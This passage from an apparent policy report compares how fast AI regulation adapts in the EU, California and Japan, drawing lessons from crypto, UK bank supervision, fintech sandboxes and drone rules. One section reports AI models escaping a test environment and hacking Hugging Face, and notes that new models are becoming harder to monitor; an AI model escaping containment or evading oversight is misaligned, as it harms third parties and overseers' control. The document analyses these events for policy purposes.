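The code was late too. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) records three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and a final version on 10 July 2025. The act's deadline was 2 May, and the duties the code explains began 23 days after it was published.

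The AI Office can propose an update when technology or risks change, and has promised a review at least every two years, so the first is due by July 2027. Signatories would then have to sign the new text. Because a company could decline to sign a stricter version, and signatories may withdraw at any time, the office has a reason not to ask for too much.

The office does not appear to have updated the code since July 2025. It has concentrated on helping companies apply it. It announced a taskforce of signatories in February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Establishment of the Signatory Taskforce of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that in July the group discussed how to implement specific measures. In October, 15 months after the code, the Commission published guidance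 on assigning responsibility for risk. Japan's ministries revised their guidelines sooner, publishing version 1.2 in the same period.

The code may not have needed a new version to deal with Claude Mythos Preview, because signatories already had to assess the risk of AI-assisted hacking under its safety chapter. The bigger problem is how much it leaves developers to decide. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that companies' biological risk evaluations are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, adds that developers don't have to disclose judgments, such as when to stop testing, as separate decisions. Japan's broad goals leave similar gaps, but the EU's AI Office can at least demand documents and run its own tests.

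### When the same ability needs less computation

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model. Legislators like these thresholds because a developer can estimate the amount before training begins, when nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do. But computation is only a rough guide to danger, and it becomes a worse guide as methods improve.

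The EU sets the threshold at 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. California's is ten times higher and, according to the California Department of Technology, includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so it covers much of the extra training behind reasoning models.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| **Threshold** | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
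| **Effect** | Model presumed to pose systemic risk | Developer has transparency duties, with heavier duties if revenue exceeds $500 million |
| **Exceptions** | Developer can contest the presumption; Commission can designate other models | None in the definitions |
| **Who can change the figure** | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Legislature |
| **Scheduled review** | None; Commission must act "when necessary" | Yearly, first due by 1 January 2027 |
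| **Maximum penalty** | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with *C* operations, and better methods halve the computation needed to produce that ability every *h* months. The computation needed will fall to a threshold *T* after *h* × log₂(*C*/*T*) months. The next table uses a hypothetical model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations.

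| Time for required computation to halve | Until the ability falls to California's threshold | Until it falls to the EU's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 months | 32 months |
| 12 months | 24 months | 64 months |
| 18 months | 36 months | 96 months |

The EU's lower threshold protects against this danger for longer, but it also catches more ordinary models as computation gets cheaper. If a company's largest training run uses 2.5 × 10^24 operations and doubles every year, it will cross the EU threshold after two years and California's after a little over five. In *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Orrick expects this kind of growth to bring more developers under SB 53 too.

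Raising the threshold exempts more ordinary models but misses more models that are efficient but dangerous, and lowering it does the reverse, so moving the figure can't fix both errors. The EU's exceptions help. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, a developer above the threshold can argue that its model's capabilities pose no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model as posing one. Both routes require someone to examine what the model can do, which takes time and expertise.

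The EU already faces the problem of too many models. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* in April that tens of models were about to pass a threshold based on 2023 technology. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. If an outdated threshold sends those staff dozens of unremarkable models, they will have less time for the dangerous ones.

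The Commission can fix this without a new statute. Article 51 of the act requires it to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, including better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Parliament or the Council then has three months to object, or six if either extends the period. An internal Commission note from February 2026 made the threshold review a priority, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, even though experts and EU governments had urged one.

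California's legislators chose to keep control of their threshold. The Assembly's analysis shows that they removed a provision allowing the state's Attorney General to adjust the definition by regulation, and replaced it with yearly advice from the Department of Technology. The department collected public comments until June 2026. If its first report recommends a different threshold, the Legislature will still have to pass another bill to adopt it.

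The two laws' penalties differ far more than their thresholds. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, a 3 percent fine under the EU law would be $600 million, while SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. The law firm Steptoe says the Attorney General enforces the SB 53 penalty. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) notes that the Commission can also restrict access to the European market, which may worry a developer more than a fine.

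### The incident that both laws missed

In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The incident was an early test of whether binding law gives governments better information.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to the state, the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Scott Wiener, the law's author, now thinks California should have adopted the tougher original bill. The law's definition of a reportable incident was less than a year old, yet it missed a serious loss of control. This was probably because legislators had concentrated on outcomes such as deaths and enormous financial losses, although a warning is most useful before such harm occurs.

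The EU did little better. According to Gao, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post. Developers' duties under the Act had applied for almost a year, but the Commission's powers to enforce them were still days away.

Both governments then moved fairly quickly. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, 22 days after it gained its powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, 2026). By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details: how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

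The Commission does not appear to have fined a model developer yet. In October, Uuk (2026) reported criticism of the pace and resources of enforcement in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. An open letter the following month urged the EU to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The signatories also wanted the EU to check developers' statements about their computation and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

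California started work on stronger rules. In August, OpenAI asked for a tougher SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Two months later, his office announced the next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). At the start of December, the Attorney General and a state senator introduced a bill that would set "speed limits" for AI development (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, 2026).

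California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53 either. In one respect, its experience supports the criticism that binding law is rigid, because the gap was obvious within weeks but closing it takes new regulations or another statute.

### Cheap corrections or powers in advance?

The best argument for guidelines is that mistakes in them are easy to correct. When European standards weren't ready, postponing the duties that depended on them took a formal proposal, votes in Parliament and the Council, and about eight months. Japan's ministries put off their detailed advice on AI agents without asking any legislature. This is an advantage while a technology is new, because early rules will probably contain mistakes.

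But officials have to use that freedom. Japan could have changed its guidelines at any time after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but eight months later it hadn't. The EU could have changed its compute threshold without a new statute, and apparently it hadn't either. In both cases the slow part was deciding to act, which a more flexible legal form doesn't speed up.

The best argument for law is that it can give regulators information and powers before an emergency. The EU's duties on model developers had applied for 248 days when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but the Commission could not enforce them until 117 days after the announcement. Japanese officials had no such powers and could only ask for information, which some companies declined to give.

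Law is much less useful if a government waits for an emergency before starting to legislate. If the EU had proposed its AI Act on the day of the Mythos announcement and taken as long as it did, it would have gained its enforcement powers in July 2031. If the law had moved as quickly as California's did from introduction to taking effect, its duties would have applied by April 2027, which is still later than open models were likely to catch up.

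The timings therefore support passing a law early, before anyone knows which capability will make it necessary. Writing general duties and powers into law is slow, but legislators only have to do it once, and officials can then use them for every later jump in capability. Early legislation works much less well for details such as compute thresholds and incident definitions, which went out of date or missed an important case within about three years in the EU and about one year in California.

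## What does the regulation of financial technology show?

Financial regulators' experience suggests that flexible rules can be introduced quickly but protect people only if someone with legal powers checks what companies do. Japan's crypto-asset exchanges had officially recognised industry rules nine months after a huge theft, whereas the amended law took effect 28 months after it. Before the financial crisis of 2007–08, a British regulator that promoted broad principles had ample legal power but failed to look closely at the banks it supervised.

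### Japan's crypto laws, one shock at a time

Crypto-assets are digital tokens, such as bitcoin, that people can transfer to one another without a bank. Most customers buy them through an exchange, a company that often also stores the tokens for them. When Mt. Gox, a bitcoin exchange in Tokyo, collapsed in February 2014, Japan had no law specifically for crypto-asset exchanges.

The table counts months from each event that led to a change in the law. These lags are differences between calendar months, so each could be off by up to a month. *Review of the Rules on Crypto-Asset Trading* (2026), a presentation by Japan's Financial Services Agency, gives the dates on which the first law and the 2019 amendment took effect. An article by the agency gives the two dates in 2025.

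| Date | Event | Months since the start |
|---|---|---|
| **February 2014** | **Mt. Gox collapses** | **0** |
| June 2015 | International bodies call for regulation of exchanges | 16 |
| May 2016 | Diet passes the first law on exchanges | 27 |
| April 2017 | Law takes effect | 38 |
| **January 2018** | **Thieves steal tokens from Coincheck** | **0** |
| October 2018 | Agency recognises a self-regulatory body | 9 |
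| December 2018 | Study group proposes changes to the law | 11 |
| May 2020 | The 2019 amendment takes effect | 28 |
| **April 2025** | **Agency publishes a paper on crypto-assets as investments** | **0** |
| December 2025 | Working group reports | 8 |
| July 2026 | Diet passes securities-style rules | 15 |
| By about July 2027 | New rules take effect | 27 at most |

Japan's first law on cryptocurrency exchanges followed international advice. In June 2015 the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, advised countries to license or register exchanges and make them check customers' identities. Japan passed its law in May 2016, according to Mondaq's *New Crypto Regulations Proposed In Japan* (2023). Exchanges had to register, hold a minimum amount of capital, keep customers' property separate from their own and manage their systems safely.

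The duty to manage systems safely was goal-based, and it did not prevent the next disaster. In late January 2018, thieves stole tokens then worth an estimated 58 billion yen from Coincheck, according to The Japan Times (2019). The 2019 amendment was more specific and required exchanges, as a general rule, to keep customers' assets offline. A private key, the secret code that authorises transfers, is hard for an intruder to reach if it is stored on a device that never connects to the internet.

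For keys kept online, the Financial Services Agency's *Summary of Report from Study Group on Virtual Currency Exchange Services* (2018) had proposed that exchanges hold enough tokens of the same kind to repay customers. Officials thus moved from a broad goal towards specific measures after a failure had shown which measures mattered. Schuett and colleagues recommend a similar progression for frontier AI, but in crypto it came only after customers had lost a great deal of money.

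The agency could act before the amendment because the 2016 law already required exchanges to register. The Japan Times reports that after the theft the agency scrutinised exchanges, found problems at many of them and approved no new operators during 2018. Officials who asked AI companies for information under Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act had no comparable power over them.

If smaller changes are counted, new crypto rules took effect in Japan in April 2017, May 2020, June 2023 and June 2026, at intervals of 37, 37 and 36 months. The 2023 changes covered stablecoins (tokens meant to keep a steady value) and information about the sender and recipient of each transfer. The 2026 changes let the government order exchanges to keep assets in Japan. Japan has therefore revised its binding crypto rules about a third as often as its AI guidelines. That is slow, but it shows that binding law can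 be updated repeatedly after it passes.

### From payments to investments

Japan first regulated crypto-assets as a means of payment, but people increasingly bought them as investments. By 2026 Japanese customers had opened more than 14 million accounts. The agency was receiving an average of more than 350 crypto-asset complaints and enquiries a month, mostly about fraudulent investment offers and trading, according to its April 2026 impact assessment.

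On 15 July 2026 Japan's Diet moved crypto-assets into the law that governs shares and other securities. Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Boost Crypto Assets Regulation* (2026) reports that the maximum prison term for unregistered trading rises from three years to ten. Under the new law, issuers who sell tokens to the public must publish information about them, insiders may not trade on unpublished facts, and exchanges must build up reserves to compensate victims of theft. Bitcoin Magazine's *Japan reclassifies bitcoin and crypto*, citing the broadcaster NHK, says the rules will take effect within a year, with a target of fiscal 2027, which begins in April 2027.

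The lag of 27 months at most for this reform is flattering because it starts with the agency's own paper, when officials had already noticed the problem. The agency's presentation lists speculation in crypto-assets among the developments that led to the 2019 amendment. Counting from the study group's report in December 2018, Japan will have taken more than eight years to bring in the full set of investor protections. (The delay was only partial, since the 2019 amendment covered crypto derivatives and tokens that work like securities.)

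Adoption will take longer still for some companies. *Passage of the 2026 Crypto-Asset Amendments* by PwC (2026) explains that existing exchanges can operate without the new registration for six months, or for up to two years if they apply for it within those six months. But the conduct rules cover them from the first day, which gives them a strong reason to prepare before then.

### Leaving the rules to the exchanges

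The fastest formal response to the Coincheck theft came from the industry. SiliconANGLE's *Japan gives local cryptocurrency industry self-regulatory status* (2018) reports that 16 exchanges agreed to create a self-regulatory body in February 2018, weeks after the theft. They could build on earlier industry associations. They founded the Japan Virtual Currency Exchange Association in March, and the Financial Services Agency recognised it on 24 October. Its first rules took effect the same day, according to Baker McKenzie's *Japanese Financial Services Agency accredits the Japan Virtual Currency Exchange Association* (2018).

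The agency left the association to write detailed rules on protecting customers' assets, preventing money laundering and running an exchange. The association could also police and punish its members. Oman Observer's *Japan grants cryptocurrency industry self-regulatory status* (2018) reports a senior official's argument that experts could write more timely rules for a fast-moving industry than bureaucrats could. METI later made a similar argument for letting companies choose how to meet a goal, but the association had powers that no AI industry body in Japan has. All 16 registered exchanges were members, and the agency continued to inspect them itself.

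Self-regulation produced rules quickly, but it did not work well enough for the government to rely on it alone. PwC notes that the documents describing new tokens were often unclear or did not match the tokens' code, and that self-regulation had failed to produce adequate disclosure. An exchange that earns fees from trading has a reason not to examine a popular new token too strictly. Cyberattacks also continued to cause losses, though those losses do not show how many thefts the association's rules prevented.

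The government's working group responded by proposing to strengthen the association in the areas where it apparently saw weaknesses. It wanted more expert staff, more income from membership fees, and an independent committee or organisation to make reviews more neutral. The group said that staff on loan from member companies should not help review individual tokens, and that the association should do more to stop its own staff from trading or holding crypto-assets. It also called for a drastic improvement in market surveillance.

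The 2026 law keeps a role for industry rules, and PwC expects cabinet orders, the association's rules and official guidance to fill in many of the details. Japan has ended up with something like METI's full model for crypto-assets, including binding duties. This took about 12 years from Mt. Gox, and at each stage the government added legal duties because the existing arrangements had not protected customers.

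### Britain's principles and Northern Rock

Britain's Financial Services Authority, a different body from Japan's similarly named agency, tried binding goal-based regulation on a much larger scale. It had 11 principles for businesses, such as treating customers fairly, alongside several thousand pages of detailed rules. In 2007 it began to promote itself as a "principles-based" regulator.

Black (2010) recounts in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* that the Authority promised four benefits. Principles would prevent misconduct that detailed rules had failed to stop, last longer in fast-changing markets, and be easier for senior managers and small firms to understand. They would also make companies focus more on a rule's purpose and less on its exact wording. Politicians also liked principles because London was competing with New York for financial business and they could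 present the approach as a "light touch".

Then, in September 2007, customers of the mortgage bank Northern Rock queued to withdraw their savings. The Authority was supposed to monitor the bank on a "close and continuous" basis, but according to Black, the monitoring was remote and ad hoc. Black also found that the Authority as a whole assumed its staff were watching the bank much more closely than they were. In METI's terms, the Authority had set goals but was not monitoring the results.

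The wider crisis revealed a similar weakness in how the Authority supervised other large banks. Lord Turner, who became its chair in 2008, told a parliamentary committee that regulators had relied too much on markets to correct themselves. Supervisors had checked that banks had the right procedures and reporting lines, but left managers to decide whether the business made sense. He also described political pressure for lighter supervision. The Authority's chief executive, Hector Sants, concluded that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles".

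The Authority dropped the "principles-based" label and kept the 11 principles, but it changed how it supervised banks. It increased its supervisory staff by 30 percent and began to question banks' business decisions as well as their procedures. Between October 2008 and January 2010 it interviewed 332 candidates for influential jobs at financial companies and rejected 25. The text of the principles had survived the crisis, as promised, but it had been little help while supervisors trusted the banks to apply it.

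### Was the Authority principles-based enough?

Black's explanation depends on the difference between how a rulebook is written and how a regulator behaves. A regulator can apply broad principles loosely or strictly, and can treat detailed rules flexibly or as a checklist. For principles to work in practice, companies and regulators must keep discussing what each principle requires, judge success by results, and share responsibility for getting it right.

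The Authority was already doing much of this when it supervised sales to the public. It developed the single principle of treating customers fairly into six outcomes that companies had to achieve. Companies had to produce evidence at every stage, from designing a product to dealing with customers after the sale. They also had to send "mystery shoppers" to test their own sales teams. Some companies offered customer satisfaction surveys as proof that they had sold suitable products. The Authority objected that financial products are hard to judge, so a customer could be happy with an unsuitable one.

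The regulator was also increasingly willing to punish companies for breaching a principle when they had broken no detailed rule. The share of enforcement actions based only on principles rose from 30 percent in 2006–07 to 44 percent in 2007–08. Black therefore suggests that the problem was arguably too little principles-based regulation, because supervisors never applied this demanding approach to big banks' financial soundness.

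The argument about the cause is persuasive. The same regulator applied the same 11 principles strictly to companies that sold to the public and leniently to large banks, so the wording of the principles cannot explain the difference. Detailed rules did not clearly do better elsewhere. Black points out that every regulatory technique in use during the crisis failed at least once.

It is less reassuring as a guide to AI, because supervision was light where companies were large, could move their business abroad and mattered to the country's position in a global industry. Frontier AI developers share all these features, so a government that relies on principles will face similar pressure to trust them. There is also little proof that strict supervision of sales worked. Black describes how demanding it was but does not measure whether customers got better products, and the next government criticised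 the Authority for neglecting this area.

Black also argues that principles need a careful approach to punishment. If a regulator penalises every small mistake, companies will demand detailed rules so that they know exactly what is allowed. If it relies on trust, dishonest or reckless companies can take advantage. Japan's planned "indirect" penalty for AI providers, which punishes only defiance, is one possible compromise. But it still depends on officials noticing that a company's safeguards are poor, which regulators failed to do at Northern Rock.

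### Testing products in a sandbox

A regulatory sandbox lets companies test new products on a limited number of real customers, under close supervision and with a restricted licence. It is meant to let officials learn about a product before it reaches the mass market. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which took over much of the Financial Services Authority's work in 2013, announced the first one in November 2015. More than 50 countries have since created their own.

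Suppose a start-up has invented a new way to make payments. It applies to the sandbox, and the regulator decides whether the product is truly new, would benefit British consumers and needs the regulator's support. If accepted, the start-up gets a case officer who helps design the test and explains which rules apply. It then offers the product to a small group of customers and reports regularly to the regulator. After six months it submits a final report, leaves the sandbox and often applies for a full licence. The regulator accepted 118 companies in five groups between November 2016 and April 2019.

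The Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, published the first evaluation of whether the regulatory sandbox helped companies raise money. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, used data on British financial technology companies from 2014 to mid-2019. The regulator chose promising companies for the sandbox, so simply comparing them with companies outside it would have been misleading. Instead, they compared companies that had already entered with companies that would enter later. In a separate test, they matched participants with outsiders of similar age, location and industry, and with chief executives of the same gender.

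Both methods produced almost the same result. Companies that entered the sandbox raised about 15 percent more capital over the next two years, or roughly $700,000 each. The chance of raising any capital in a given quarter rose from 6.1 to 9.2 percent, according to VoxEU's *How regulatory sandboxes help fintechs raise funding*. A revised version of the study, *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020, revised 2023), also found that participants were more likely to survive and obtained more patents.

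Cornelli and colleagues think the sandbox helped partly by giving companies a stamp of approval. The effect was strongest in the first two quarters after entry, before investors could have learned much from the tests. Help with the rules seems to have mattered too, since companies whose chief executives had a background in financial law benefited less. The comparison is careful but can't completely rule out that the regulator picked companies just as they were about to do well.

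All these results measure the companies' success, not the safety of their products. Investors who trust the regulator's approval will provide more money whether or not the regulator has spotted every danger. Cornelli and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme was too new for them to evaluate its effects on consumers or financial stability. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) also studied the same sandbox's commercial effects, namely growth, funding and benefits to the rest of the industry. The evidence therefore supports sandboxes as a way to help start-ups, but gives almost no indication of whether they prevent harm.

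A similar scheme for frontier AI would give officials earlier access to new models, which could shorten the part of the response lag spent noticing a change. But a six-month test would be too long. The time horizon of the best models doubles about every 3.6 months, so the tested model would be well behind the frontier by the end. Limiting the number of customers is also a weaker safeguard for AI. A faulty payment app mostly harms the people who use it, whereas one customer with a model that is good at hacking can harm thousands of people who don't use it.

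### How far the comparison with frontier AI goes

Finance and frontier AI both change quickly, and regulators in both fields know less about the products than the companies do. Soon after Japan's first crypto law took effect, exchanges were offering trading with borrowed money and start-ups were selling new tokens to raise funds. The companies understood these products far better than officials did. Outsiders often learned about problems late, such as a token whose code did not match its description or a bank that was more fragile than its supervisors knew. AI developers' published accounts of their safeguards could be wrong in the same ways.

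But financial regulators had advantages that AI officials mostly lack. Banks and, from 2017, Japanese crypto exchanges needed official permission to operate, so a regulator could refuse a new company or threaten to shut down an existing one. Supervisors could also demand records and inspect premises. Financial records are imperfect, but an inspector can at least compare the tokens an exchange holds with what it owes its customers, whereas no similar calculation reveals everything a new AI model can do.

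The losses were also different. Most victims of a crypto theft lose money, which an exchange with adequate reserves can repay, but money can't undo the harm from an attack that shuts down a hospital during an emergency. This difference has limits, since the 2008 crisis cost many people their jobs and homes even if they had never bought a risky financial product. Still, a regulator can more easily justify learning from failures when most of their victims can be compensated.

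These differences make the lags in finance more worrying for AI. A theft is easy to notice, and the agency already had legal powers when thieves robbed Coincheck, yet the amended law came into force 28 months after the theft. At the current rate, AI time horizons would grow nearly sixfold in the nine months that the exchanges needed to get their association recognised. In 28 months they would grow about 220-fold, or 16-fold if they doubled only every seven months.

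Crypto also has a close equivalent of open-weight models in decentralised exchanges. A government can license an ordinary exchange, but a decentralised one is software that carries out trades with little human involvement once its developers have released it. Japan had been registering ordinary exchanges for more than eight years when the working group behind its 2026 law found no established method of regulating decentralised ones. The group recommended studying other countries' rules, learning more about the apps that connect people to decentralised exchanges, and warning users about the risks.

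## What do drone rules show?

The harm a slow rule does depends heavily on what the law allows in the meantime. Japan, the United States and Europe forbid the riskier kinds of drone flight until an official permits them, so slow rule-making mainly delays useful flights. But developers can release most AI models without official permission, so an equally slow AI rule leaves the public exposed to any harm the models do. A ban protects the public much less from people who fly illegally.

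### From the prime minister's roof to a new law

In April 2015 a small drone carrying slightly radioactive material turned up on the roof of the Japanese prime minister's office. Japan had no drone rules at the time, according to 50 Sky Shades' *Japan to introduce new UAV regulations* (2015), although farmers routinely used drones.

The Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism (MLIT) had a bill by 14 July. The Diet passed it on 4 September (DECN, 2015), and it took effect on 10 December (Space Daily, *Drone laws tightened in Japan as police deploy air-to-air take down unit*, 2015). Japan had a law within five months of the incident and was applying it within eight. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had just missed a deadline for national drone rules (Reagan, *Japan Ups the Drone Regulation Game with New Rules*, 2015).

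MLIT moved quickly partly because it left the harder questions for later. In a July 2015 note, it called the bill an emergency measure to set basic rules and said standards for aircraft and pilots would come later. The law required permission to fly near airports, above 150 metres or over crowded areas. It also required approval to fly at night, out of the pilot's sight, or close to people and property. MLIT issued its criteria for granting permits on 17 November, 23 days before pilots needed permits.

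From December 2015, the law required MLIT's approval before any risky drone flight. Before then, a new use of drones was legal until somebody banned it, so people on the ground were unprotected for as long as a ban was delayed. Most new AI models today are likewise legal until somebody bans them.

### Which steps needed a law

Japan then relaxed the restrictions in stages, through statute and changes to MLIT's permit criteria. The dates in the table come from MLIT's history of the law, its explanation of the 2025 criteria and the Cabinet Office's *On the New "Level 3.5" Flight Scheme for Drone Deliveries*.

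| Step | Instrument | Start of the count | In effect | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permits for risky flights | Law | Passed, September 2015 | December 2015 | 3 months |
| Registration of drones | Law | Promulgated, June 2020 | June 2022 | 24 months |
| Flights out of sight over populated areas | Law | Promulgated, June 2021 | December 2022 | 18 months |
| "Level 3.5" flights | Permit criteria | Prime minister's instruction, October 2023 | December 2023 | 2 months |
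| Simpler applications, aiming at approval within a day | Permit criteria | Official recommendation, May 2024 | March 2025 | 10 months |

The table starts counting after the Diet passed each law, so it understates how much longer statutes took. Japan needed laws to create new duties, such as registration, and to set up the pilot licences and aircraft certificates that flights over populated areas now require. It also needed a law to lift an outright ban. Baker McKenzie's *Recent Amendments to the Civil Aeronautics Act Regarding Drone Flights* explains that, before December 2022, nobody could fly a drone out of sight over a populated area without an assistant.

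Japan classifies these as "Level 4" flights. At Level 3, the drone flies out of sight over land where people are unlikely to be. A delivery company had to post observers or signs to keep people out of the area below the route, and hold the drone back when traffic was passing below.

Level 3.5 replaces the observers and signs with a camera on the drone, which the pilot uses to check that nobody is underneath. If the pilot has a licence and the operator is insured, the drone can cross roads and railways more freely. The ministry approved a company's flight on 8 December, before it had formally created the category (MLIT, *Approval of Japan's First Level 3.5 Drone Flight*, 2023).

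Level 3.5 flights needed no new statute because they are still legally Level 3 flights, since the drone may not fly over pedestrians. MLIT's *On Applying for Permission for Level 3.5 Flights* (2024) says that operators themselves declare that they meet the conditions. They need not submit most of the usual documents, but they must keep them in case the ministry asks for them.

The permit criteria are formally guidance, but a company that ignores them can't legally make the flight. MLIT can therefore change what companies do by revising the criteria, while MIC and METI mostly can't do so by revising the AI Guidelines for Business.

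MLIT has also used guidance to replace a fixed number with a goal. In March 2025 its guideline on flying several drones at once limited each pilot to five. After further trials, the second edition removed the limit but required operators to check that their safety measures still work as they add drones.

Permission doesn't guarantee that companies will use it. According to an industry presentation published by Wakayama City, strict certification still makes Level 4 hard to use. The Cabinet Secretariat's *Sector Indicators for Drones* counts only 17 local government delivery schemes in the year to March 2026, though costs may partly explain that. It also counts 87 accidents that year and 369,265 registered drones, or about one accident for every 4,200 drones. Accidents per flight would be a better measure, because many registered drones may hardly fly, which would make the rate look reassuringly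 low.

### Fourteen years in the United States

Congress first told the FAA in 2012 to integrate drones into American airspace, according to the FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*. Before the FAA had a general rule, companies needed individual exemptions to fly drones commercially. By 1 September 2015 they had filed 2,650 applications and the FAA had approved 1,407, according to DRONE.jp (2015).

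The small-drone rule of 2016 ended most of this. It let companies fly drones of up to 55 pounds in daylight and within the pilot's sight, as AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026) describes. An amendment in 2021 allowed some flights at night and over people. That year the FAA also adopted a remote identification rule, which requires drones to broadcast their identity and position. Pilots had until September 2023 to comply, but the FAA delayed enforcement until March 2024.

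Rules for flights beyond the pilot's sight have taken much longer. The FAA had been working on a rule for more than four years when it announced its proposal, according to FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*. It published the proposal on 7 August 2025, after missing Congress's September 2024 deadline. It then missed the president's 1 February 2026 deadline for the final rule, as DroneXL (2026) reports. The White House has been reviewing the final text since 10 July. The review was still under way on 3 December, four days before Congress's next deadline, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

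DroneXL attributes the delay to a dispute about which aircraft must give way. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position would have to yield to a drone in some circumstances. Ryan notes that the FAA reopened public comment on this point in January, and that a government audit later found gaps in the agency's planning to prevent collisions. Extra months spent on that problem may well be worthwhile.

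The FAA's delay still hurts companies, their customers and possibly disaster victims. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* points out that having to keep a drone in sight is a serious limitation after disasters, when the search area may stretch for dozens of miles. Operators can apply for individual waivers, but some useful flights presumably never happen. However, the delay has not given anyone the right to fly unsafely out of sight.

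### How Europe's method scores a flight

PwC Consulting's *ReAMo Project Monthly Report* (2026) describes the European Union's three categories of drone flights: Open, for flights within the pilot's sight; Specific, for riskier flights, such as those out of sight; and Certified, for the most dangerous ones. In the Specific category, the binding regulation generally requires operators to assess their risks and obtain authorisation, but lets them choose most of the precautions.

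The usual way to do this is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), developed by JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities. The EU's aviation safety agency publishes SORA as an acceptable way to comply and can update it without amending the regulation. Operators may propose another method if it meets the same requirements. SORA is therefore goal-based guidance under a binding law, close to what METI originally proposed.

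Japan recommends a version of SORA adapted to its own law, and MLIT's April 2026 collection of cases describes how companies used it. In November 2025 the company Sora-iina flew medicine and household goods around Shin-Kamigoto, an island town in Nagasaki.

1. **Describe the flight.** The operator sets out the aircraft, area, crew and purpose. Sora-iina planned to fly out of sight to a hospital and the town hall.
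2. **Score the risk on the ground.** The score runs from 1 to 10 and depends on factors such as the drone's size and the number of people below. The company used census data and counted traffic at two busy places, one of them near a kindergarten and a primary school. If the flight was safe enough there, it was safe enough elsewhere in the area.
3. **Classify the risk in the air.** There are four classes, based on the chance of hitting a crewed aircraft. The authorities issued a notice to pilots, and the company told aviation groups about the flight.
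4. **Combine the two.** The result is one of six levels, from I to VI. This flight was at level II.
5. **Find the safety objectives.** Japan's version has 24, such as having a crew that can handle emergencies. The level determines how rigorously the operator must meet each objective, from optional to high.
6. **Check the plan and revise it.** If the aircraft, crew or organisation falls short, the operator changes the plan. The results go into the flight manual, which the crew must follow.

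The last step allows for local precautions. Sora-iina tested the radio signal at heights up to 70 metres, and its staff measured the wind just before take-off.

SORA is much less vague than an instruction to "ensure safety" because it specifies how demanding each objective is, while letting operators choose how to meet it. An official also reviews their choices before the flight, so operators can't adopt whichever interpretation is most convenient.

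The method relies on a fairly good understanding of how drones cause harm. The danger from a falling drone depends largely on its weight, its speed, and the number of people below it. An AI model's new ability may not fit any existing scale, so a similar method for AI would need a way to look for dangers missing from its list.

MLIT has also tested possible changes before adopting them. Counting traffic is laborious, so the ministry tried estimating the number of people from mobile phone data. The estimates didn't match the counts, and it concluded that phone data could help operators choose where to count but couldn't replace counting. It could wait for better evidence because operators had to keep counting in the meantime.

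### What a month of delay costs

Suppose a new use of a technology brings benefits worth *b* a month. It causes expected harm of *h₀* a month without a rule and *h₁* with one, and the rule doesn't reduce the benefits. If regulators ban the use until the rule arrives, people miss a net benefit of *b* − *h₁* for each month of delay. If regulators allow it, each month of delay causes *h₀* − *h₁* in expected harm that the rule would have prevented.

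The table uses invented figures to illustrate a 12-month delay. Benefits are $10 million a month, and harm under the rule is $1 million a month.

| Harm without a rule | Cost of delay if banned until permitted | Cost of delay if permitted until banned |
|---|---|---|
| $4 million a month | $108 million | $36 million |
| $50 million a month | $108 million | $588 million |

A ban is the better default only if unregulated use does more harm than good (*h₀* > *b*). Most AI products, such as a translation app, almost certainly belong in the first row, and banning them until officials had written rules would be wasteful. A model that could disable hospitals might belong in the second. A 1 percent monthly chance of a $5 billion disaster is an expected harm of $50 million a month. Proposals to require approval before release therefore make the most sense for a small number of very capable models.

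The default also affects whether companies want a rule soon. A drone company that can't fly has a strong incentive to press officials for a decision and give them evidence that the flight is safe. But an AI company that can already sell its model may gain from delay, and it often holds the evidence that officials need.

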